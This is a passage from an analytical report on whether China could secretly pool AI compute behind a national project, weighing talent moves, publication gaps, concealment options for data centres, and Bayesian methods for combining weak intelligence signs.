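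The best public evidence on the wider pattern is ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), which relays an investigation by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left the big internet companies in the year to November 2026. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team alone, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. A smaller group went to Alibaba, and several former leaders founded companies. A Baidu vice president left to run the AI institute of Sany, a construction machinery maker.

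Tencent's 30 recruits are the closest these figures come to showing researchers gathering in one place, and pay is enough to explain their moves. Specialists with three to five years of experience can command 10 million yuan a year, about $1.4 million, and recruiters say an offer to a senior DeepSeek researcher has to reach twice that. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that ByteDance has offered its AI team special stock options to stop them from leaving. If the state were assigning people to a project, it would have little reason to let companies bid against each other for them. Staff also seem free to quit. Pang Tianyu, a chief research scientist at Tencent, resigned less than nine months after he joined.

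One move in the list was to a public institution. Liu Jing, who led the later stages of training for Baidu's Ernie models, joined the Zhongguancun Academy, a young research institute in Beijing. A single move like this is normal in any year, but if ten people from different companies joined the same institute within a few months, that would be hard to explain without some central decision.

DeepSeek would be an obvious centre for a national effort, since the state already holds a small stake. But ChinaTechNews reports that few people have left the company, and its hiring looks ordinary. *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026) describes about 150 posts that the company advertised on 8 September, all in engineering rather than research. *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (Chow, 2026) reports that outsiders had worked out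 by May, from the company's job advertisements, that a team building agent software would be one of its core units. If these advertisements stopped while the company kept growing, it would be worth asking where the new staff came from.

This evidence is biased in a way that could hide a pooled effort. Much of Tech Planet's account comes from recruiters, who see people change jobs on the open market, but someone ordered to join a secret project would not go through a recruiter. Engineers who keep large clusters running are also hard to follow because many of them rarely publish. Many Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet, so an analyst can easily mistake two people for one.

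A researcher's disappearance from a company page is weak evidence too. If one researcher in ten changes jobs each year, an analyst who follows 300 people will see about 30 of them vanish from their employers' pages for ordinary reasons. Companies also remove names to keep recruiters away. The useful figure is the number of people who drop out of public view and are still missing a year later, but by then a project could be well advanced.

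Job moves are most likely to reveal a new campus (case A), if the state wants the researchers near the machines. Linked sites (case B) need a core team drawn from several operators, but the team could be small and work remotely. When the state redirects a private cluster (case C), the staff can stay in the same offices with the same employer. Their travel might become more restricted, but the most senior people already face tighter restrictions.

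### Flerov in the library

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov made the best-known inference from missing papers. In 1940, he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. Ordinary fission starts when a neutron hits the nucleus, so they repeated the experiment deep underground in a Moscow metro station to rule out stray particles from space, and got the same result. A short report appeared in the American journal *Physical Review* that summer.

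Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and nuclear research there largely stopped. Flerov joined the armed forces and trained to maintain aircraft equipment, but he kept thinking about chain reactions. Late that year he travelled to Kazan, where many scientists had taken refuge, and tried to persuade senior physicists to resume the work, but they thought the country had more urgent needs.

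Early in 1942 Flerov's unit was near Voronezh. The university had moved its staff away from the front, but the library still had foreign journals, and Flerov went to see how physicists abroad had responded to his discovery. He found no response, and then noticed that there were no new papers on fission at all, even from the well-known physicists who used to write them. Fission had been one of the most exciting topics in physics, with about a hundred papers in 1939 alone. Flerov concluded that the Americans had made the work secret, which they would hardly do unless they thought a bomb was possible.

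Flerov wrote to officials, and in April 1942 to Stalin. He argued that the silence was evidence of intense work abroad and that the Soviet Union had to start its own programme at once. The government ordered uranium research to resume that September, and Igor Kurchatov, Flerov's former supervisor, took charge the following year.

It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because Soviet intelligence had better evidence. In autumn 1941, a spy in London had passed on a secret British study of the bomb. Flerov, who knew nothing of this, had reached the right conclusion from public journals, but he couldn't learn from them where the work was going on or how far it had got.

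Anyone copying Flerov's method should be cautious, because scientists can stop publishing before a large programme exists. In 1940, physicists in the United States agreed among themselves to hold back papers on fission. The government was then spending very little on the subject, and its first grant for it had been $6,000. The army didn't set up the Manhattan Project until the summer of 1942. If Flerov had visited the library in late 1940 and drawn the same conclusion, he would have believed in a large programme that didn't yet exist. At first, the missing papers showed only that physicists took the danger seriously.

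### When silence is informative

Flerov's inference worked partly because fission papers had been so frequent. If papers appear at random at an average rate of r a month, the chance of seeing none for t months is

P(no papers) = e^(−r × t)

At an average of eight papers a month, the chance of three months without one is less than one in a billion. But a laboratory that publishes a major technical report every four months on average has a 37% chance of going four months without one and a 5% chance of going a year. These figures assume random timing. Papers cluster around conference deadlines and product launches, so long gaps are more common than calculated.

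The stop also has to be sudden, because a field that slowly runs out of problems publishes less each year as its researchers move to other topics. It helps to compare the field with others. Other kinds of physics kept appearing in the journals that Flerov read, so a shortage of paper or the general disruption of war couldn't explain why fission research had disappeared from them.

Several groups stopping publication at the same time is even stronger evidence. One laboratory may stop publishing because its director left or an experiment failed. Rival universities that all stop in the same months have probably agreed to stop or been told to. If five laboratories each had an independent 5% chance of publishing nothing in a given year, the chance of all five publishing nothing that year would be about three in ten million. But competing companies watch each other, and if one stops publishing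 to avoid helping its rivals, the others may well follow.

### Are Chinese laboratories going quiet?

Chinese developers published a great deal in 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January with a detailed paper, and *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version in September. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models in April and a technical report in May. Baidu opened its Ernie 4.5 models at the end of June, and Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K2 in July. In December DeepSeek released V3.2 with another report. Anyone could download the finished models, so outsiders could check some of the claims in the papers.

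The evidence for 2026 is patchier but doesn't suggest that open publication has stopped. Alibaba said after Lin's departure that it would do even more with open models. ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, included a paper by Gu's former team at ByteDance. Chinese engineers openly published their work on training across distant data centres, and the laboratory leaders who met the Asia Society felt no pressure to close their models.

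Chinese laboratories do not show the pattern that alarmed Flerov. They published at a fairly high rate, and there is no sign that several of them stopped together. This is evidence against a national project that had already absorbed the main private laboratories. It is much weaker evidence against one that used a few dozen people from each, because the remaining staff could keep publishing. A proper test would count each laboratory's technical reports and open models every month, and separate papers on large-scale training from the rest. A total for all AI papers would be nearly useless, because China publishes so many that a few hundred missing researchers would make no visible difference.

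Companies also differ in what they normally release. ByteDance has kept its most capable models closed while publishing research on other subjects, so another closed ByteDance model would be almost no evidence of pooling. Alibaba has long released both open and closed models, and in September 2025 it kept its largest Qwen3 model closed. It would be more surprising if DeepSeek or Moonshot suddenly stopped releasing open models, because both built their reputations on them.

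Even then, commercial secrecy would be the first explanation to consider. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and amount of computation, citing both competition and safety. Other American developers have also begun to disclose less about their methods, without any national project requiring it. A Chinese company that gets close to the frontier, or plans to list on the stock market, has the same reasons to stop sharing its work freely.

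A company that keeps secrets for profit still has to sell something, so it continues to launch products, promote its test scores and advertise jobs, and its researchers usually continue to publish on less valuable subjects. If a laboratory's products stagnated while its scientists stopped publishing altogether, commercial secrecy would be a poor explanation. The laboratory might be failing, but then it would lose staff to rivals, and recruiters would notice.

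Regulation could produce a closer match to Flerov's pattern. If Beijing adopted the restriction on foreign access to top models that officials reportedly discussed in 2026, several developers might stop releasing open models in the same month. Such a sudden stop by groups that had published steadily would be good evidence of a state decision. But that decision would govern who may use Chinese models, and every company could keep training its own models on its own chips.

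## Ways to conceal a pooled effort and what they cost

Most of the Chinese data centres that outsiders have measured belong to companies that advertise them. If the Chinese government wanted to keep a pooled project secret, it could make the evidence much weaker, but each way of doing so would require more money, time or computing power.

The cost depends largely on whether Beijing hides capacity (that a large number of chips exists) or purpose (whose model the chips are training). Purpose is usually cheaper to hide, because the data centre can stay in plain view and nothing has to be built. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the two as separate problems, since inspectors would have to look for secret data centres and also check that the operators of known ones had accounted for all the work done there.

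| Option | What it hides | Sign it weakens | Sign it leaves or creates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building underground | Capacity | Halls and chillers in satellite images | Excavated rock, power lines, waste heat | Delay, probably of years |
| Many smaller sites | Mostly capacity | The size and heat of any one site | Links between sites, repeated purchases | 2 to 30% more computing |
| A declared commercial data centre | Purpose | Suspicion about the building | Capacity without visible customers | Rent and displaced customers |
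| Private clusters redirected by order (case C) | Purpose | Nearly every physical sign | Disrupted services, slower products | Lost revenue and research time |
| Computing abroad | Capacity, from anyone watching only China | Power and satellite evidence in China | Foreign owners' records | Dependence on those owners |

### Underground and underwater

Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, calls underground data centres "an expensive solution" and says most of them occupy existing caves, mines or military shelters. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* reports that the bunker company Survival Condo's lowest quote for a data centre was $45 million, for a site with four floors for computers and eleven for living quarters. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts a large surface site with 237 MW of computing equipment at $9.0 billion, or about $38 million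 per megawatt, including chips.

Neither figure gives the extra cost of putting a frontier cluster underground, but a state could probably afford it because so much of the money goes on chips. Suppose the building, power supply and cooling make up 30% of the cost of a site like Omaha. If going underground tripled that part, the total would rise from $9.0 billion to $14.4 billion. The state plan that Bloomberg described would spend about $59 billion a year on data centres.

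Heat is a harder problem, because an underground gigawatt site would have to carry nearly all of it to the surface in water or air, and the equipment there would be visible unless something else disguised it. In a year, the site would give off enough heat to warm about 1.4 cubic kilometres of rock by 10°C, and rock conducts heat so slowly that the halls would overheat long before the heat spread that far. Semafor notes that cool ground reduces the need for cooling equipment, which is true of a small bunker but would make little difference at this scale.

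The digging also takes time. A gigawatt data centre would need about 200,000 square metres of floor at the density *How to Catch a GPU* gives for a 10 MW one. With ceilings 8 metres high, workers would have to remove 1.6 million cubic metres of rock. Broken rock takes up more room than solid rock, so this might come to 200,000 truckloads, or about 270 a day for two years.

China has dug on this scale before. In 1967 soldiers began work on a secret plutonium plant inside a mountain at Fuling, near Chongqing. By Chinese accounts they spent about eight years removing some 1.5 million cubic metres of rock, and the government cancelled the unfinished plant in 1984. Modern machines are much faster, but a surface campus takes only 12 to 20 months from cleared land to first operation. An existing mine or tunnel would save time if it were big enough and close to a large power supply.

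Putting the cluster on the sea floor would solve the heat problem but make almost every other problem worse. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 sealed pods. Each pod would draw more power than any underwater pod that outsiders have verified.

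Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would have about two an hour. Many faults need a technician to clean or reconnect a cable, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod, so the operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment. Building the cluster would also be conspicuous, because only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables.

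Teague and colleagues conclude that an underground site would be easier than an underwater one, and an ordinary-looking industrial building easier still. Equipment could arrive in normal shipments, and nobody would be surprised to see staff coming and going. They expect both kinds of land site to be easier to detect than an underwater one once they are running. Outsiders would most likely notice an underwater site during construction.

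### Fordow

The best-known recent attempt to hide a sensitive plant inside a mountain is Iran's uranium enrichment site at Fordow, near Qom. Iran built it on a Revolutionary Guard base, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. International inspectors later obtained satellite images showing construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, but Iran said it had decided to build the plant only in 2007.

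Western intelligence agencies noticed unusual activity at the mountain in about 2006. Iran then moved an anti-aircraft battery to the site, which suggested that something important was inside. But the agencies became confident that it was an enrichment plant only in 2009. That September Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, about the site, apparently because it had learned that the site was no longer secret. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced the discovery. Iran didn't start enriching uranium there until the end of 2011.

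The agencies therefore found the tunnelling quickly but took around three years to establish its purpose, two years before the plant ran. An underground AI campus would be easier to find by its power use, because a frontier cluster draws hundreds of megawatts and 3,000 centrifuges probably draw no more than a few. But China digs far more tunnels than Iran does, for railways, mines and missile forces, so one more would attract less attention.

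Fordow's size also helped outsiders work out its purpose. American officials argued that 3,000 centrifuges were too few to fuel a nuclear power station but enough to make material for a bomb. Outsiders can't infer an AI cluster's purpose from its size, because a company's commercial model and a national project need the same number of chips.

The wider nuclear record is mixed. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an inspection system designed around declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Those states either gave up their weapon programmes or had them exposed before they had a bomb, although Iraq came close to building one. A later, stronger system has had no known major failure, but a site that nobody ever found would not appear in that record. Inspectors in both systems depended on tips from national intelligence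 agencies.

### Many smaller sites

Splitting a project among smaller sites (case B) avoids the digging. Each site needs less cooling and fewer staff, and attracts less public attention. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, but only "if they have the chips to begin with". Dispersal does not reduce the number of chips that factories must make or smugglers must bring in.

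Estimates of the computing penalty range from 2% (Liu) to 30% (Scher and Thiergart). With a 30% penalty, a run that would take 100,000 chips 100 days on a single site would take a month longer or need 30,000 more chips.

Dispersal becomes harder as frontier training runs grow. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the amount of compute China can concentrate behind one laboratory matters much more than the national total. It judged that China had enough chips to match a run on about 100,000 GPUs and might keep pace up to 300,000 to 500,000, but it expects a single frontier model to need millions by 2030. Splitting a million chips into groups of 5,000 would require 200 sites, each with its own technicians, power connection and deliveries. Outsiders might find one site by luck and could then trace others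 through shared suppliers or network equipment.

### Hiding in plain sight

A project inside a declared commercial data centre does not need to disguise the building, because observers expect to see chips, chillers and power lines there. Scher and Thiergart point out that some data centres run governments' classified networks, which would make inspections politically difficult. So a hall that officially held government systems might be even better cover than a commercial one.

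A pooled effort would have fairly few large data centres to hide among, since only 52 Chinese centres had more than 10,000 AI chips in September 2026. A single-site project of 100,000 H100-equivalents could plausibly fit in only a handful of places, and analysts could try to identify the customers of each.

Redirecting private clusters by order (case C) makes even that question less useful, because an owner that was already training a large model can truthfully say it still is. The owner has to hide only who decided what the model is for.

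If an H100-equivalent rents for $2 an hour, borrowing 100,000 of them for 100 days would forgo about $480 million in revenue. Building the same capacity at Omaha's cost per H100-equivalent would take about $4.5 billion, before any premium for hiding it. Borrowing an existing cluster for one run therefore costs about a tenth as much as building one in the open.

The rental figure probably understates the loss to China, because its companies can't easily replace the chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts China's share of compute at 12%, compared with 77% for the United States. The same training run would therefore use more than six times as large a share of China's compute as of America's. The company that gave up its cluster would also fall behind competitors that kept theirs. If the order lasted a year, the company's customers might notice that it had stopped releasing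 new models, and Beijing would have to compensate the company or accept a weaker national champion.

### Computing abroad

Training on chips in Malaysia or Singapore would not show up in Chinese power figures or satellite images of China. But foreign landlords, cloud companies and customs services would have records of the chips, and some of them would answer questions from Washington. The half-trained national model would also be stored on hardware that Beijing didn't control.

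Even fairly small schemes have attracted attention. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, describes a December 2025 investigation by The Information alleging that DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of banned Nvidia chips, obtained through "phantom" data centres in Southeast Asia. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such data centres. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) relays a Reuters report that American officials had used location trackers in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, typically hidden in the packaging. They tracked only selected shipments under investigation, so most diverted servers presumably travelled without a tracker. Still, a project that needed 100,000 foreign chips would have to avoid this kind of attention many times.

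### How many people would have to keep quiet

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If each of N people has an independent chance p of revealing the secret in a given year, the chance that nobody does is

P(no leak) = (1 − p)^N

If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the secret in a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that 200 people would all keep it for a year would be about 82%. For 5,000 people, it would be below 1%.

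The number of people involved matters less if most don't know the secret. An underground campus might need thousands of builders, but they could all believe they were digging a command bunker. Technicians at 20 linked sites would know they were maintaining AI chips but might never learn which model the chips were training. Under any of the five options, only the project's leaders and core researchers, perhaps a few hundred people, would certainly understand it.

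Case C adds the fewest new people to that group. The cluster already has staff who have signed confidentiality agreements, so perhaps only the officials who issued the order, a few executives and the managers who allocate machines would know about it. But unlike engineers hired for a secret project, the researchers who lost their machines would not have agreed to take part, so they would have a grievance and want to know why.

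### Whether Beijing would want secrecy

One reason to hide a project is to protect it from sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that relatively cheap attacks could disable America's best AI data centres for months, as described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The report also says that China makes key components for those sites and could exploit that. Chinese data centres are presumably vulnerable to physical attack too. Teague and colleagues note that any strategy of deterring a rival's AI project depends on locating its compute, so Beijing would have more reason for secrecy if Washington adopted such a strategy. Even then, Beijing might need to hide only which of its large data centres held the important run.

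Secrecy could also delay an American response, such as tighter export controls or a larger American programme. China may lose little from tighter controls on chip sales, though. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that Washington had recently loosened its rules but that, according to the commerce secretary, China had bought none of the newly permitted chips. China has more to lose from controls on the about one million H100-equivalents that Chinese users rent abroad and on the foreign equipment that its chip factories still need.

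Discovery of a hidden effort might provoke a stronger reaction than openness would have. After Fordow was exposed, the UN Security Council imposed harsher sanctions on Iran in 2010, and American aircraft bombed the site in June 2025. Foreign analysts would see an announced AI campus as one more large data centre, but if they found the same campus under a mountain, they would assume the worst about its purpose.

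China also gains a good deal from making its models available abroad. Lohn argues that cheap Chinese models undercut American AI services and weaken the leverage the United States would otherwise have as the world's supplier. A model kept secret for government use would have neither effect. RAND adds that China's shortage of compute already limits the AI services it can offer abroad, and a secret project would take chips away from that work.

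The people whose help Beijing needs would mostly prefer publicity. Investors in a company like DeepSeek want products and a stock-market listing. Local officials compete for data centres and want credit when one opens. Talented researchers can earn millions of yuan at private firms and build a reputation by publishing, so a secret laboratory would have to pay them more or order them to join.

Lohn also warns against assuming that Beijing shares the American fixation on having the most advanced AI. If he is right, a giant secret frontier project is less likely to exist. Beijing would have a much better reason to hide a model for cyber operations or intelligence, which might also need less compute.

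A government can also keep a project secret at first and publicise it later. China kept the organisation of its first atomic bomb programme secret for years, then announced the test on the day it happened. A pooled AI project might likewise stay hidden only until it had something to show. A single training run takes months, and Beijing could accept some disruption for that long, such as to customers in case C, that would be hard to sustain for years.

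### How the answer changes with size

A determined state could probably hide even the computing capacity of a project, up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. It would most plausibly spread the chips among ordinary-looking buildings, and the main difficulty would be obtaining the chips unnoticed. But a project of that size would have only about a fifteenth of the compute at Colossus 2. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, the hidden project would reach a given level of capability about two and a half years after a project that used all of Colossus 2.

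Concealing several hundred thousand H100-equivalents would require dozens of secret sites or a very large excavation. Hiding their purpose would still be fairly easy if China's companies had enough suitable clusters to redirect. The view that outsiders would see the machines without knowing what they were for has the most support at this scale.

A new campus built for a pooled project would be too large to hide at a gigawatt or above. But a company could announce the campus as its own, so outsiders could know about the campus without knowing about the project.

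Open development has real advantages for China, so Beijing would probably hide a national effort less thoroughly than it technically could. The absence of public traces therefore gives some support to analysts who think no such project exists. This evidence is weakest against a short training run on private clusters, which Beijing could keep quiet with so little difficulty or loss that even a modest reason for secrecy would be enough.

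## How to weigh the signs together

No sign of pooling is both easy to observe and hard to explain some other way, so an analyst has to combine several weak ones. People tend to do this badly. ASPI, an Australian think tank, describes an experiment from a textbook by Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer. Horse-racing experts predicted results from a few facts about each horse, then from many more. Their accuracy stayed at 15 to 20% while their confidence rose steadily.

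The CIA hoped that arithmetic would help. CIA's *Theorem for Prediction* describes a mathematical simulation of crisis forecasting that the agency's Office of Current Intelligence designed in the summer of 1967. Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, explains the method, which he tested as a CIA analyst. The analyst starts with the odds that a hypothesis is true and updates them after each new sign:

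revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The analyst judges only the likelihood ratio, by estimating how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and how probable if it were false. Zlotnick cites research suggesting that people judge single items of evidence better than the whole body. He concedes that the formula can't correct a mistaken judgement about any one item.

### Five weak signs

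Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst gives pooling a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19. Five signs then appear: tighter travel rules for AI researchers, a new law on exit bans, less foreign access to company records, limits on foreign use of the best models, and extra guards at large data centres. The analyst thinks each sign is 1.5 times as likely if Beijing is pooling compute as if it isn't.

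If the signs are independent, their ratios multiply:

1/19 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 0.40

Odds of 0.40 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 29%.

But all five could follow from a general policy of guarding technology. Suppose Beijing is one and a half times as likely to have that policy if it is pooling, and that under the policy the five measures are equally likely with or without pooling. They then count as a single sign:

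1/19 × 1.5 ≈ 0.079

The probability rises only to about 7%. The truth is probably in between. If the first sign had a ratio of 1.5 and each later one multiplied that by 1.1, the probability would reach about 10%.

Zlotnick describes the same problem in a military crisis. A big power has been threatening a small neighbour, and reports arrive that its troops are moving toward the border. After weeks of threats and military alerts, the analyst already believes that the big power is at least applying heavy pressure, and troop movements are almost as likely in a campaign of pressure as before an invasion. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the reports are weak evidence of an invasion, even if they look strong in hindsight. Likewise, an analyst who already accepts that Beijing is guarding its technology should change their estimate very little after one more travel rule.

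Repeated news coverage can cause a cruder kind of double counting. Many outlets reported the travel curbs and the $295 billion plan, but much of that coverage relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and ten articles based on one Bloomberg report count as one piece of evidence.

### Which signs have high ratios

A sign has a high likelihood ratio if it would very rarely appear without pooling, even if pooling wouldn't often produce it. Gigawatt campuses fail this test, because Chinese companies can afford them and build or plan them for their own use. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Alibaba alone plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. At the cost per megawatt of Google's Omaha site, that would pay for about 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment. New fibre routes, large orders for Huawei chips and official interest in general AI are also common without pooling.

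The most telling observations would be hard to explain as ordinary business or industrial policy:

- a rule that gives one project first claim on other organisations' machines
- heavy, synchronised traffic between sites with different owners
- a state buyer with no customers that equips several sites at once
- senior engineers from rival companies who move to one city and drop out of view

False reports limit even these ratios. Suppose a genuine priority order would have a 10% chance of leaking within a year if Beijing were pooling compute, and a convincing fake has a 0.5% chance of appearing whether or not it is. An apparent leak would have a ratio of about 21 and raise the analyst's probability of pooling from 5% to just over 50%. If fakes were four times as common, it would raise the probability only to about 24%. If no order appeared, the probability would fall only to about 4.5%, because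 a real order would probably have stayed secret.

An analyst's opinion of the hypothesis also affects which reports seem credible. Zlotnick writes that in 1962 Cuban refugees claimed to have seen objects that looked like medium-range missiles near Havana. Analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never be so foolish as to send missiles to Cuba had trouble believing the refugees.

Some events change the odds of pooling without being signs of it. In 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow against putting missiles in Cuba. An analyst working mechanically might have treated the warnings as evidence that missiles were coming, although Kennedy hoped they would prevent that. Similarly, an American national AI project could push Beijing toward pooling, but it wouldn't be a sign of a Chinese project. For such events, Zlotnick suggests that analysts imagine the odds are even and estimate directly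 how far the event would move them.

### When a search finds nothing

The same arithmetic applies when a search finds nothing. Suppose the analyst divides the initial 5% probability of pooling into 1% for a new campus (case A), 2% for linked sites (case B) and 2% for redirected private clusters (case C). A satellite search would find a new gigawatt campus 95% of the time in case A. In cases B and C, or if there is no pooling, it would find a new commercial gigawatt campus 60% of the time.

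If the search finds none, the likelihood ratio for case A is 5/40, or one eighth, and the probability of case A falls from 1% to about 0.1%. Cases B and C stay at about 2% each, so the total probability of pooling falls only from 5% to 4.2%.

China has gigawatt campuses under construction, so a campus is a useful sign only if it lacks a plausible commercial owner and customers. Failing to find such a campus is weaker evidence, because a company could front for the state. If a company would do so half the time under case A, and an unexplained campus would turn up only 2% of the time if case A were false, finding none would roughly halve the odds of case A.

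Webster expects any covert programme to use deliberate concealment, which would make a search that finds nothing even weaker evidence. Outsiders can't easily judge how much weaker. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, public information gives little idea of what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining all their methods.

A search that finds nothing also goes out of date. Zlotnick cites Soviet assurances in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed them had to allow for a later change of policy. With data centres, the technology changes too. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. At that rate, a site just small enough to escape a search based on power or heat could hold twice as much computing after 18 months without drawing more power.

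### What each kind of evidence could show

| Evidence | Case A: new campus | Case B: linked sites | Case C: redirected clusters | How early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Capacity, strongly | Capacity, weakly | Almost nothing | New lines before opening, consumption afterwards |
| Satellite images | Capacity, strongly | Capacity of known sites | Almost nothing | From land clearing |
| Chips and purchasing | Capacity, sometimes use | Use, if one body equips several owners' sites | Use, if accounts show a large new tenant | From the first order or contract |
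| Fibre links | Almost nothing | Use, strongly, with access to the traffic | Almost nothing | New equipment before the run, traffic once it starts |
| Official documents | Decision | Decision | Decision, if the order leaks | Possibly a year or more before chips move |
| Researchers | Use or decision, if they gather in one place | Weak evidence of a decision | Little, unless many fall silent together | Moves around the start, publication gaps months later |

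Case B is hardest to detect with methods that look for one large facility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects whistleblowers, and records that track each chip from the factory, to remain useful even if developers split training among fairly small clusters. If a country has agreed to neither, outsiders have to rely on spies, leaks and incomplete sales data.

### Warning time

For a new campus (case A), land clearing could be the first warning. If the first building opened 12 to 20 months after work started, as at the campuses in Inner Mongolia, and the project then trained its first model in about 100 days, the model would be ready after roughly 15 to 23 months. A project that needed the whole campus would take longer. Horinger, a much smaller campus, had only three AI buildings running after 34 months.

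Analysts would need some of that time to work out what the campus was for. If they noticed the site after three months and took a year to establish its purpose, they would have at most eight months left before the first model. Western agencies took about three years to establish the purpose of the Fordow site.

There is less warning if the hall is already built. It takes about three months to go from buying the chips to first using them, so a project that ordered chips for an empty hall could have a trained model in six or seven months.

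Case B may need only network equipment, and data-centre build times are a poor guide to how long that would take to install. The run itself would last about 100 to 130 days. In case C, the model could be finished about 100 days after the state's order, or sooner if the state took over a run that the company had already started.

Documents might reveal a decision much earlier, but the earliest ones are usually vague. A government that waits for a sign with a high likelihood ratio may not get one until training has begun. If it instead reacts to the first mention of pooling in a Chinese plan, it will mostly be reacting to the computing-network programme.

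### Preparation and intent

A state can prepare for something it has not decided to do. Soviet intelligence had trouble distinguishing preparation from decision in the early 1980s. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike. There was no evidence that NATO intended one. The speech is in a collection of Soviet documents from the National Security Archive (2018), an American institute that publishes declassified records.

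The resulting effort, Operation RYaN, gave KGB officers abroad a list of things to watch. A February 1983 directive listed blood banks, civil defence shelters and the activities of church leaders. The Archive considers many of these very poor indicators of an attack, but thinks that watching missile depots might have shown whether one was imminent. According to the directive, an attack would also come under the guise of manoeuvres, so anyone who believed it had to treat an ordinary exercise as a possible attack.

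That November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet forces responded with unusual military measures, and a former general in the missile forces recalled going on combat alert. Soviet defence minister Dmitry Ustinov said afterwards that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for war.

There is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, and the degree of danger remains disputed. The National Security Archive (2015) published a review in which a US presidential advisory board judged that the exercise may have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The CIA had played down the danger in 1984.

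Public writing about Chinese AI sometimes infers intent from preparation in a similar way. Strider (2025) presented its map of data centres as a "coordinated, state-directed campaign" that combines commercial growth with military modernisation, but most of the organisations it screened had no military, defence or sanctions ties. According to TIME, *America's Superintelligence Project* predicts longer waits for Chinese-made transformers and generators, and says the delays "will be a sign" that China is diverting components for its own use. Buyers already face long waits, though, and rising demand could lengthen them without any decision by China.

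### Fitting new signs to a settled view

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. International inspectors reported finding no evidence of stockpiles or revived programmes, according to the Arms Control Association. But they couldn't account for some of Iraq's old weapons and materials. American analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war and were determined not to repeat the mistake. They readily accepted reports that fitted their suspicions and explained away contrary evidence. The group that searched Iraq after the invasion reported in 2004 that the country had no chemical or biological weapons and had not restarted its programmes.

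Iraq's record gave the analysts good reason for their initial suspicion, but they mistakenly treated weak new reports as confirmation. Many of the claims about biological weapons came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who was lying. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that an official commission concluded he had influenced assessments even in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge. An agency could therefore think it had evidence on several subjects when much of its confidence came from the same man.

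A settled view of Chinese AI could have a similar effect. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Michael Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, as assuming that China's best AI is "behind the curtain" and saying that Americans should always assume so. He was talking about undisclosed capabilities, not pooled compute. The assumption may be prudent for planning, but an analyst can't treat it as a finding, because no observation would count against it.

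Writing down likelihood ratios before the signs appear can help analysts avoid overstating them later. An analyst who had given another travel rule a ratio of 1.1 would find it harder to call the rule decisive when it arrived. Analysts using the watchboard that Hannas and colleagues proposed already choose their indicators in advance. They could also record how often each one appears in an ordinary year and which observations would lower the odds of a pooled effort.

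## How uncertainty about China enters American arguments for racing

If China's most important AI work might always be hidden, some Americans conclude, the United States can't afford to slow its own. The argument runs roughly like this:

- China could pool its compute behind one frontier project.
- American observers might not notice in time.
- Coming second to such a project would be disastrous.
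- The United States should therefore not slow down, even if nobody has seen a project.

Advocates of racing mostly point to Chinese progress that is already public, and cite a possible hidden project as a further worry. But this worst-case argument is the hardest to answer with evidence, because nobody has observed such a project.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, MeriTalk reports. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's claim that the two countries are "neck and neck". The commission was referring to emerging technologies in general, and added that the leader varies by technology.

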